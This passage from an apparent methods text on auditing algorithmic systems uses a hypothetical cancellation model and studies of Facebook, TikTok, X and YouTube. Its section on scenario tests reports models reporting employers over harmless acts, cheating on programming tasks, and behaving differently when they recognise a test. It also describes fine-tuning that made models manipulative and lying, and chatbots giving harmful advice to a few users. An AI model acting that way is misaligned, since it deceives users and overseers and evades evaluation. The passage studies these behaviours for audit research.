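This assumes independent trials. If the auditor had saved money by having 20 accounts join and cancel 20 times each, the model might have treated each account much the same way every time. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts by the same account, the 400 attempts would carry about as much information as $400/(1+19\times0.5)$, or 38, independent ones, and the range would widen to 18–46 per cent.

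Such an audit can establish a pattern and how much time it takes from users. It can't show how many real customers give up on hold, because the auditor decides when to abandon her test calls. It also can't show that the telephone page raises the company's score.

### Ways of collecting behaviour

Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five kinds of audit. Two of them are reading the program's code, which black-box access rules out, and surveying users about their experience. In the other three, the auditor records the system's outputs using automated queries, test accounts or the help of real users. Bandy adopted most of this scheme but left out the surveys and added the label "carrier puppet" for test accounts whose activity affects other people.

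Automated collection, or scraping, was the most common method in Bandy's review, used in 30 of the 62 audits. One of them, by Latanya Sweeney, covered 2,184 Google searches for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with black people. Scraping can cover many cases, but the researcher usually assigns nothing at random, so it mostly describes what a system does without showing why. A program with no history may also get a different answer from a customer of ten years who makes the same query. Scraping is no use for testing a cancellation page that only subscribers can reach.

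Twelve of the audits used test accounts, which let the auditor control the user details presented to the system. Test accounts work well for comparisons but poorly for estimating how common something is, because the auditor invented the users. They also tend to be new, with short, tidy histories, and running them often breaches a platform's terms of service. Only three audits used accounts that could affect other people. The cancellation audit would also do so if it involved telephoning the company, because 400 extra calls would lengthen the queue for real customers.

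Sixteen audits relied on real users, whom researchers usually recruit and pay. These users have histories and knowledge that test accounts lack. In one audit, 183 people checked what data brokers had recorded about them and found 40 per cent of the attributes "not at all accurate". The auditor can also randomly assign tasks to users, which supports some conclusions about causes. The main weakness is that the people who sign up may differ from other users. If the cancellation auditor advertised for volunteers, she would attract people who were already angry about the telephone queue and would overestimate how often it appears.

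The counts, which include four code audits, add up to more than 62 because some researchers combined methods. Fifty of the audits looked for discrimination or for distorted search results and recommendations. Only five concerned what Bandy calls exploitation, meaning the misuse of personal information or other people's content. So when the review appeared, researchers had a lot of experience with auditing, but very little with auditing conduct like the telephone page.

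### Facebook's delivery of advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook then decides which members of it see the advertisement. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) asked whether Facebook's decision could skew who saw an advertisement when the advertiser had asked for everyone. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, which Facebook showed millions of times.

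Facebook held an auction for each opportunity to show an advertisement. The winner depended on the advertiser's bid, how likely people were to respond, and how relevant Facebook expected the particular user to find the advertisement. Ali and colleagues ran competing advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that any difference in who saw them had to come from the advertisements. In the experiments on race, they counted only a difference between simultaneous advertisements as skew, not an uneven audience in itself, because black and white users may be on Facebook at different hours.

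Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to infer it. They uploaded a list of white voters from one group of areas and black voters from another, so that Facebook's figures for each area would indicate race. A second list swapped the two groups of areas, so that a local difference, such as a preference for cheap houses, would not be mistaken for a racial one. About a tenth of the advertisements went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race remained unknown.

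When only the budget varied, the audience was over 55 per cent men for the cheapest advertising campaigns and under 45 per cent men for the most expensive, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach. The content of the advertisement had a much larger effect. On average, a bodybuilding advertisement's audience was over 75 per cent men and a cosmetics advertisement's was over 90 per cent women, although neither was targeted by sex.

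Ali and colleagues tested whether the gender skew in Facebook's ad delivery came from users' clicks or from Facebook's own predictions. They made stereotypically male and female ad pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the picture. When the ads were targeted at all US adults, the people who received them were nearly 60 per cent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent men for the invisible "female" ones, much like the results for the visible versions. Viewers could not have caused that difference, so Facebook must have been classifying the pictures automatically.

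The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job with five pictures each. The advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier advertisements and 75 per cent black for taxi driver advertisements. Most differences between jobs remained statistically significant after correction for 55 comparisons. The job figures for race are less reliable than those for sex because this test did not use the swapped lists. The housing test did use them, and the share of black users in its audiences ranged from 51 to over 72 per cent.

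Someone who never sees a job advertisement may lose a chance at the job. The pattern was clear for these advertisements, though Ali and colleagues say they can't generalise to all advertisements for lumberjacks. It is less certain that the third condition for antisocial objective-pursuit was met. Ali and colleagues had told Facebook to optimise for clicks, and the skew came from Facebook's predictions of relevance, but they did not show that a more even delivery would have earned fewer clicks.

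The US housing department had sued Facebook shortly before the paper appeared, and Facebook had replied that there was no evidence that its delivery system discriminated. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements, using new software called the Variance Reduction System. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports outside experiments on this system with real advertisements. The system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

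The settlement allows this outcome because Meta can comply by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group. Compliance also depends on how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. An advertisement shown ten times to one woman and once each to ten men would count as perfectly balanced, even though only one of the eleven people who saw it is a woman. An alternative tested in the evaluation reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the extra expense was avoidable.

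### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which is automated analysis of their personal data. It defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. If a company pays an influencer to praise its lipstick on TikTok, her video falls outside the ban because TikTok isn't paid to promote it.

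Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested TikTok with pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair were matched by sex, location in Germany and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For a day, a program searched for videos on the pair's topic, watched them to the end, liked them and saved them. Then each account browsed its feed for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, watching videos on its topic and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because their software couldn't reliably classify political videos.

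The six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. A model that reads both images and text classified the advertising by topic and as either formal advertisements, for which TikTok receives money, or other commercial videos, which the creator may or may not have labelled. The baseline is the share of commercial videos on the same topic that went to accounts in the same age group with other interests.

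| Account | Formal advertisements on its topic | Other commercial videos on its topic | Baseline for other commercial videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 12 of 326 (4%) |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 (19%) | 214 of 233 (92%) | 82 of 333 (25%) |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 |
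| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 (24%) | 82 of 93 (88%) | 4 of 473 (1%) |

TikTok passes under the law's definition but fails under a broader one, so the result depends on which definition is used. Solarova and colleagues conclude that the law should cover all commercial content, and that platforms should have to find and label it themselves.

The evidence that TikTok obeys the existing ban is weaker than it looks. The three minors received only 28 formal advertisements between them, against 515 for the adults. This is good evidence that TikTok shows minors fewer formal advertisements, but 28 is too few to rule out profiling, and the gaming account's three out of seven was significantly above its baseline.

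The larger finding also needs careful interpretation. These accounts had shown a strong interest in beauty, fitness or gaming videos by searching for, liking and saving them. A feed full of beauty videos will contain mostly beauty advertising even if the recommender takes no account of what is an advertisement. So the table shows that minors receive advertising matched to their interests, which is what worries Solarova and colleagues, but it doesn't show that TikTok selects advertisements for them differently from other videos. Comparing these percentages with the share of ordinary videos on each topic would help to show whether it does.

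The study also used only one account for each combination of age and interest. The statistical tests treat every advertisement as a separate trial, as if the cancellation auditor had counted 20 attempts by one account as 20 customers. The gaps are so wide that this hardly matters for the general result, but it matters more for finer comparisons, such as whether minors get more closely matched advertising than adults. Solarova and colleagues infer harm from other research on how adolescents respond to persuasion, rather than measuring it.

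### Scenario tests and automated auditors

A language model can say almost anything, so an auditor can't list its possible outputs the way she could list the three cancellation pages. In a scenario test, she instead gives the model a situation that might elicit misconduct and scores its response against a rule. If the company replaced its pages with a chatbot, a scenario might involve a customer who has asked twice to leave and mentions that she finds telephones difficult.

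The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023), is an early large example of behavioural testing. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player earns points for achievements. A language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception and injury to other characters. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well, and could reduce the harm by instructing or steering the players differently. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the design is still unusual in recording both the score and the harm. An auditor needs both to show that pursuing a higher score increases harm.

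DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, tests behaviour closer to commercial use. Its 660 prompts invite six kinds of manipulative design, such as favouring the developer's own products or encouraging a lonely user to treat the chatbot as a friend. Other language models graded the replies of 14 models and found such conduct in 48 per cent of replies on average, with individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. A company could well profit from some of this conduct, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether any company does.

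Fixed prompts test only the first reply, but a chatbot may start to obstruct a customer only when she insists. Automated auditors therefore use a second language model to play the user. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and the auditing model improvises the conversation, including the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. A third model then grades the transcript. Anthropic released an open-source auditor called Petri in October 2025, with 111 starting instructions and results for 14 models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best in those results, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking invites suspicion because Anthropic tested its own model, but anyone can rerun the program. A second version, released in January 2026, added more scenarios.

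One of Petri's early results shows how hard such transcripts are to interpret. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have responded more to the narrative pattern than to any danger. A scenario about a cheated customer could trigger a similar response, and the tester would then learn how the model continues a familiar plot.

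Graders also make mistakes, and few tests have a published error rate, but the TikTok audit does. Two people checked 113 of its videos by hand. One found that the model had classified the type of advertising correctly in 90.3 per cent of them, and the other found 88.5 per cent. Errors of that size are too small to produce a gap between 92 and 6 per cent.

They can ruin an estimate of something rare. Suppose a chatbot obstructs customers in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 18 bad conversations and 98 good ones, so the apparent rate is 11.6 per cent instead of 2, and most of the flagged conversations are innocent. If the auditor knows the share of bad conversations the grader catches, $h$, and the share of good ones it flags, $f$, she can correct the result:

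$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-f}{h-f}=\frac{0.116-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.02.$$

But the correction depends on how accurately she knows $f$. If she believed $f$ was 11 per cent, her estimate would fall to 0.8 per cent. When misconduct is rare, people need to read the flagged transcripts.

### Questionnaires for antisocial traits

Some researchers give a model a personality test instead of a scenario. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires for the human traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). They also asked whether training could induce these traits.

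The smallest training set had 36 items from two questionnaires on Machiavellianism. Each example paired a statement with the answer that would score highest for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The researchers reworded some statements so that each answer was correct half the time, because otherwise a model could have learned just to agree. They made eight versions of each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, 56 in all. Four of each model's versions had dark traits and the other four had the opposite traits.

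Lulla and colleagues then tested the models on a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training data. The original models averaged 2.73 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, and those trained on the 36 items averaged 4.22. The models also behaved differently on tasks outside the training data. In moral dilemmas where the harmful act was wrong on any common view, the Machiavellian models endorsed it 54 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the originals. When they could gain by lying to another player, the Machiavellian models lied in an average of 1.43 of three trials, against 1.03 for the originals.

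A very small amount of training can shift a model's answers broadly, and training in the opposite direction lowered the scores. Memorising 36 answers would not produce these effects, but they don't establish that the questionnaires measure a trait.

Personality questionnaires are useful for people because psychologists have compared people's answers with their behaviour, and because personality changes little over a few days. A language model may answer differently as soon as someone changes its instructions. The questionnaires also failed to distinguish between the traits in the trained models. Models trained to be psychopathic scored 3.58 for psychopathy and 3.96 for Machiavellianism, and all four dark versions scored highest for Machiavellianism whatever their training. A simpler description is that the models had learned to give villainous answers in general.

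Lulla and colleagues reply that the models reproduce patterns they had measured in 318 human volunteers. Their statistical model predicted psychopathy in people fairly well from other answers and behaviour, but for narcissism it did worse than guessing the average score for everyone. The human data therefore give only weak support to the claim that narcissistic models mirror narcissistic people.

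Every test also asked the models for a number or a yes-or-no choice. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that training had left the models too prone to short answers to be of much general use. Nobody observed the models dealing with customers. If a model that scored 4.22 also obstructed people who wanted to cancel, its score might be a quick early warning, but someone would have to measure the obstruction to know. Most learned decision systems can't answer such questions; the cancellation model, for example, can only choose a page.

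### Whether tests predict conduct in deployment

An auditor who uses test accounts on the live system observes its behaviour directly, so she has little to predict. The company's model sent those 120 accounts to the telephone, and it does the same to similar customers unless it can distinguish her accounts from theirs.

Estimating how often this happens to real customers is harder, because the answer depends on who they are. Suppose the model shows the telephone page to 60 per cent of people who have written to the help desk and to 5 per cent of everyone else. If half the auditor's accounts have written to the help desk, she will see the page in 32.5 per cent of trials. If only a tenth of real customers have, the true figure is 10.5 per cent. Her measurements for each group are correct, but she lacks the proportions needed to combine them, which the company has. The same arithmetic may explain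 why OpenAI and the AI Security Institute ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders.

Tests of language models have a further problem, because testers often send prompts to the underlying model, while customers use it with a company's instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and access to their accounts. The instructions alone can have a very large effect on behaviour, as they did when GPT-5 cheated on programming tasks. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

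A clean test result is much weaker evidence than a bad one. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained and the sycophantic GPT-4o update both did well on routine tests, which didn't include the situations where the problems appeared.

Testers can improve their chances of detecting this behaviour by basing scenarios on real complaints and checking their results against data from volunteers. They also have to repeat their tests. Bandy notes that companies update their systems so often that findings quickly go out of date, and he calls for more replication. The cancellation model changes every month, so a March audit describes only that month's version. The auditor should keep her script and scoring rule for the next audit and budget for another 400 subscriptions.

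## Counterfactual probing by changing one fact about the user

The 400 accounts in the cancellation audit may show that customers over seventy see the telephone page more often than others. That wouldn't establish that age is the reason, since older customers may also have different plans and dealings with the help desk. To isolate age, the auditor can use counterfactual probing and compare pairs of accounts that differ only in date of birth.

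### Two applications and one changed name

In January 2018 the British newspaper The Sun requested car insurance quotes for imaginary drivers who differed only in name. Admiral quoted £1,333 to insure a 2007 Ford Focus in Leicester for John Smith and £2,252 for Mohammed Ali, according to Insurance Times' *Investigation by The Sun finds Hotmail users pay higher premiums*. The newspaper collected 60 quotes across ten cities through the comparison site GoCompare, and more through similar sites. The Leicester pair differs in both first name and surname, but MEND's *Car insurance more expensive for ‘Mohammed’ than for ‘John’* (2018) describes a pair that differs only in first name, John Smith and Mohammed Smith, whose quotes were £233 apart.

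Admiral's chief executive, David Stevens, pointed to the company's anti-fraud software, which looks for details that an applicant has "implausibly changed". A reporter who enters the same car and address under a second name does something very similar, so the surcharge might come from the repeat application. An auditor can check this by submitting John Smith's application twice. If his second quote is also higher, the name isn't the cause. She should also toss a coin to decide which name goes first.

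A BBC radio programme repeated the test a month later on five comparison sites. "Muhammad Khan" got quotes that were on average £140 to £280 higher than those for a white BBC producer, according to Insurance News' *Ethnic minorities ‘quoted more for UK car cover’*. Gangcuangco's *New probe suggests racism in motor insurance* puts the largest gap at £360. In most cases the gap remained when the programme changed its IP address and the driver's home address, which makes it less likely that one odd address or computer caused the result.

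Paired quotes can also show that a company ignores a fact. The consumer organisation Which? (2016) compared a driver who had lived in the UK since birth with one who had settled there in 1994, aged ten. Most insurers quoted both drivers the same price. Admiral and three related brands charged the second driver less than 1 per cent more, but Hastings Direct charged 30 per cent more, quoting £994.19 instead of £766.92.

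A gap between two quotes doesn't show the reason for it. *Admiral charges Hotmail users more for car insurance* reports that Admiral admitted charging up to £31 extra for some email addresses because it associated them with more accidents. An insurer might instead charge Hotmail users more because they rarely shop around, and the gap would look the same. The quotes also can't show whether software learned the surcharge or an underwriter set it.

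One pair is also weak evidence if the system behaves partly at random. Suppose the cancellation auditor opens 200 pairs of accounts, with one customer in each pair aged 40 and the other 72. Both see the telephone page in 20 pairs and neither does in 120. Only the older customer sees it in 48 pairs, and only the younger in 12. The difference is $(48-12)/200$, or 18 percentage points. If $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of mismatched pair and $n$ is the number of pairs, the standard error is

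$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 3.7 points here, so the plausible range is 11 to 25 points. The 12 reversed pairs may be chance, or age may sometimes work in a customer's favour. To find out how much chance contributes, the auditor can add pairs with the same date of birth and count how often they disagree.

### When the user's history reacts to the system

An insurance quote depends mainly on a form, which an auditor can fill in again with one answer changed. A social media feed also depends on what the user has done there, and her actions depend on what the feed has shown her. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) describe a platform as an unknown rule with two inputs. One is the signal $S$, the facts about the user that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age. The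 other is her history of posts and reactions. They write $\pi$ (pi) for her policy, the rule by which she reacts to whatever appears.

Real users aged 25 and 55 differ in both signal and policy. Let $Y$ be the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and let $\mu(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\pi]$ be its average for users with signal $s$ and policy $\pi$. Comparing the two groups then gives

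$$\mu(s_1,\pi_1)-\mu(s_0,\pi_0).$$

Suppose customers over 70 see the telephone page 50 per cent of the time and customers aged 40 see it 15 per cent of the time. If customers with the older group's habits but a recorded age of 40 would see it 42 per cent of the time, then 8 points of the 35-point gap come from the recorded age. The other 27 come from habits, such as writing to the help desk. A survey of real customers can't supply the 42 per cent figure, because few 40-year-olds behave exactly like customers over 70.

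Morosini and colleagues' solution is to give many accounts the same policy, assign the signal at random and estimate

$$\mu(s_1,\pi)-\mu(s_0,\pi).$$

A platform with a fixed policy may show the "older" account angrier posts than its twin on the first day. The two accounts will then react to different posts, and by the second week their histories will have diverged. The estimate includes this divergence, which is right if the question is what eventually happens to a user, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the platform would have produced on the first day.

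### The field test on X

Morosini and colleagues tried this on the social network X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by GPT-4o acting as one of 14 personas. Each persona combined demographic details from the US census with a political type from the Pew Research Center. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

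Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to a baseline profile, 20 to a profile with a different age, 20 to one with a different gender and 20 to one with a different location. X could get the age from the declared date of birth, but would have had to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. Profile pictures showed landscapes or other non-human subjects, so they didn't reveal any of these traits.

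Each account had four daily sessions on the For You feed, where X's algorithm selects the posts, and four on the Following feed, which shows posts in time order. The sessions produced more than 200,000 post views in total. The researchers calculated how much more common six kinds of post were in For You than in Following, then tested whether changing an attribute altered that difference.

Averaged over all personas, only two of the 18 estimated effects of changing one fact about the user were significant at the 5 per cent level. An older age raised the extra share of toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the extra share of polarising posts by 1.60 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome.

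For individual personas, however, a joint test for each kind of post rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Some were positive and others negative, so they largely cancelled out in the average. The count of 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each persona's three comparisons share one baseline group of 20 accounts, and an unusual baseline would distort all three. Morosini and colleagues call this analysis of individual effects exploratory and rely on the joint tests.

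An average effect near zero is poor evidence that a system ignores an attribute. Suppose half the subscription company's customers have written to the help desk. If an older date of birth raises the share who see the telephone page by 20 percentage points in that half and lowers it by 20 in the other, the average effect is zero even though age affects the results in both halves. The auditor can estimate the effect separately in groups she chose beforehand, but this needs many more accounts. If she searches through enough groups, she will find some effects by chance.

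A null result can also mean that the system never registered the changed fact. If X doesn't infer gender from display names, changing the name doesn't test the effect of gender. This problem is less likely in the cancellation audit because the company records dates of birth, but the auditor should still confirm that the account page shows the date she entered.

Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o doesn't have to behave just like a person. It only has to follow a fixed policy realistic enough to trigger personalisation, because any constant bias in its behaviour cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona. This holds for a constant bias, but not if X responds differently to accounts that behave oddly, for instance by giving their declared age more weight. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when it has little history.

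The instructions given to the accounts seem to have mattered more than the altered attributes. Toxic posts were 80 per cent more common in For You than in Following for left-leaning personas, with no clear difference for right-leaning ones. But the personas differed in more than politics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ideology. The researchers also couldn't observe X's score, so they don't know whether any of these differences raised it.

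### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

An auditor can also keep the history the same and change what the user does next. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) to find out whether YouTube pushes people towards partisan videos or people would choose them anyway. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of real people in a US panel. Most came from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare in the population.

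For each real person's watch history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three each followed a fixed rule: take the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation, or a random homepage recommendation. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by its channel. They defined the user's preference as the difference in partisanship between the real person's videos and a rule-following account's videos.

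The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had watched. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from their sidebar recommendations, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

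This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 weren't driving these viewers further than they would have gone themselves. It is weaker evidence about where their tastes came from, because YouTube had been recommending videos to the real viewers, perhaps for years, while they made their choices. What the researchers call preference may therefore include the effect of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and they can't recreate the older version.

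The X test measures how a platform responds to a changed attribute when behaviour follows the same rule. An auditor needs this kind of test to find out whether a company treats older customers worse. The YouTube test measures what happens when a user with a given history leaves the next choices to the platform, which would suit a complaint that a shopping site makes people spend more than they had planned.

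Replaying real histories also helps with the objection that altered cases may not resemble any real person. If the cancellation auditor puts a 72-year-old's date of birth on the record of a student who plays games all night, the model may never have processed such a record, and its response would tell her little about how it treats pensioners. She can reduce the problem by starting from records that volunteers supply and making only changes that leave both records in a pair looking like those of real customers. Some artificiality will remain. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, for example, compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and can't rule out that a slower test would have given different results.

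### Attributes that change other facts

If a 72-year-old user had been born 32 years later, other facts about her would be different too. She might have a newer phone and a different plan, and she might write shorter messages to the help desk. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition that takes these consequences into account in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same, or equally probable, had the same person belonged to a different group.

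In their notation, $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ is everything else on record, $U$ stands for background factors that nothing on record causes, and $\hat Y$ is the system's decision. Let $\hat Y_{a'}$ be the decision that a person would have received if her attribute had been $a'$. If her real attribute is $a$ and the rest of her record is $x$, fairness requires

$$\Pr(\hat Y_a=y\mid x,a)=\Pr(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)$$

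for every decision $y$ and every other possible value $a'$. Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. The first is to infer the person's background factors from her record. The second is to change the attribute, and the third is to work out how her record, and then the decision, would have changed as a result.

The result can contradict that of a paired application. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Let $A$ be 1 for that race and 0 for others, let $U$ measure aggression, and let the taste for red be $X=A+U$. Suppose an insurer charges £400 plus £100 for each unit of $X-A$, which equals the driver's aggression, $U$.

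A driver with $A=1$ and $U=1$ has $X=2$ and pays £500. If he had belonged to the other race, his taste for red would have been $X=1$ and he would still have paid £500, so the pricing is counterfactually fair. It looks discriminatory in a paired test because the auditor changes only his declared race and leaves $X$ at 2, and the formula then gives £600. Another insurer, which never asks about race and charges more for red cars, passes the paired test but fails the counterfactual one because it charges drivers for a taste that has nothing to do with their risk.

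To use the definition, an auditor has to know what the attribute causes. Kusner and colleagues set out three levels of assumption. The weakest requires knowing only which recorded facts the attribute doesn't affect. Decisions must then be based on those facts alone, but there may be none. The next level assumes a hidden cause. In a study of 21,790 law students, for example, they assumed that test scores and grades depended on race, sex and an unmeasured quantity they called knowledge. The strongest level specifies exact equations, which treat the part of each score that race and sex don't explain as specific to the individual. Even perfect experiments generally can't confirm these equations, because infinitely many sets of them fit the same data.

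Demographic parity is a simpler criterion that only requires each group to receive the same distribution of decisions and needs no causal model. Some critics have argued that counterfactual fairness is nearly the same as demographic parity, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this.

Kusner and colleagues argue that "race" and "sex" are each shorthand for many narrower facts, some of which an experimenter can change. They are replying to people who conclude that race or sex can't be a cause because it is often impossible to change such an attribute alone. Changing the name on an application, for example, changes the race that a reader perceives. An auditor should therefore limit her claims to the fact she changed. If she tests 200 pairs that differ in date of birth, she learns how the model responds to a date of birth. A model that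 treats older customers differently because of how they write would pass this test, so she also needs pairs with the same date of birth and different messages.

### Changing whether the harm pays

None of these probes establishes that the harmful conduct raises the score, which is the third condition for antisocial objective-pursuit. To test this, the auditor can vary whether the conduct would raise the score while changing little about the customer.

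The idea comes from a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't have lit the fire if he had been sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if Alice's car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

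The cancellation model earns one point for each account still open on day 30. Suppose that of 100 customers who ask to leave, 20 would change their minds whichever page they saw, 40 would stay only because the telephone page made them give up on cancelling, and 40 would leave regardless.

| Customers | Open after telephone page | Open after plain button | Open after plain button, with the outcome guaranteed |
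|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who would stay anyway | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 whom the telephone page defeats | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 who would leave anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The last column imagines that the 40 defeated customers' accounts would stay open even if they saw the plain button. The button then scores as well as the telephone page, so under the definition the model shows the telephone page in order to keep those accounts open. It doesn't intentionally keep the first 20 accounts open, because they would have stayed open anyway. Ward and colleagues ensure this by requiring the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that makes the alternative as good. Formally, if $\pi$ is the actual policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the score, they require

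$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}].$$

The right-hand side is the alternative's expected score when, in the circumstances $W$ only, the outcomes $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$.

The same test can separate a means from a side effect. If the plain button worked only after a twenty-minute delay, and the same 40 customers gave up, it would also score 60, so wasting customers' time is a means to the score. The headaches from a page in pale grey type are a side effect, because giving the same headaches to people who saw the button would leave its score at 20.

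Ward and colleagues also define intention purely by behaviour, so the word needn't imply a mind here. An observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does, without having to know its objective. This definition agrees with the original one if the system always finds the best policy for its circumstances and acts as it did before only when doing so scores strictly higher on its objective.

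The auditor can't guarantee an outcome for real customers, but the company's own rules may guarantee one. Suppose a cancelled annual plan stays open until the paid year runs out, and the model can see that date. A customer with 31 days left will still have an open account on day 30 whichever page she sees, so the model gets its point. A customer with 29 days left will have a closed account by then if she manages to cancel. If the telephone page appears to 34 per cent of accounts with 25 to 29 days left, but to only 6 per cent of those with 31 to 35, then the model rarely shows the page when doing so can't affect whether it gets the point.

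Customers' characteristics barely change over a few days, so they could hardly explain such a drop. Company policy doesn't explain it well either. A manager who wanted renewal fees would obstruct both groups, since a customer with 31 days left also pays for another year if she fails to cancel. Only the score depends on the 30-day cutoff. This supports an instrumental explanation, in which the model shows the telephone page because doing so raises its score. Retraining the model on a different objective would be a more direct test, but an outsider can't do that.

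If the telephone page appears equally often on both sides of the line, the model may still be pursuing its objective against users. It may not use the expiry date, or it may have seen too few such accounts to learn that the telephone page gains nothing there. Both pages earn the same point when the outcome is guaranteed, so the button has no advantage either. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going right, so by the behavioural test it had never intended to get the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

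Behaviour can also stop for an unrelated reason. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. It more plausibly refused because the added sentence drew attention to the explosive than because it had been trying to teach the user and no longer needed to, as a naive reading of the test would imply. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that naming C-4 made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

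A second change that doesn't affect the payoff can help expose such accidents. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word but continued when he said "apple" instead. These were single demonstrations, so an auditor would need to repeat each version many times. For the cancellation page, she could compare accounts with 41 to 45 days left to those with 46 to 50. The model gets its point in both groups, so a drop there as large as the one at day 30 would suggest that something other than the score caused it.

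## Finding harm that falls on few users

Comparing two accounts that differ in one fact works only if the auditor chooses the right fact to vary. The chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues learned to give harmful advice to 2 per cent of simulated users and sound advice to the rest, so an auditor posing as a typical user would have seen nothing wrong.

### What an average hides

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the subscription company gives the cancellation model a fourth page to choose from. The page has a large button marked "Finish" that accepts a discount and leaves the account open, misleading customers into thinking they have cancelled. The model learns to mislead 60 per cent of the customers who apologise in messages to the help desk, and 1 per cent of everyone else. Apologetic customers make up 2 per cent of all customers.

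Only 2 per cent of customers are apologetic, so an auditor who recruits customers at random may not meet one. The chance that $n$ customers include none is $0.98^n$, which first falls below 5 per cent at $n=149$. Even with 149 customers she would learn little, because the page would mislead roughly three of them, and on average one or two of those three would not be apologetic.

The overall rate is $0.02\times0.60+0.98\times0.01$, or 2.18 per cent. Suppose the auditor wants to tell this model from an older version that misled 1 per cent of everyone. From each version she needs about

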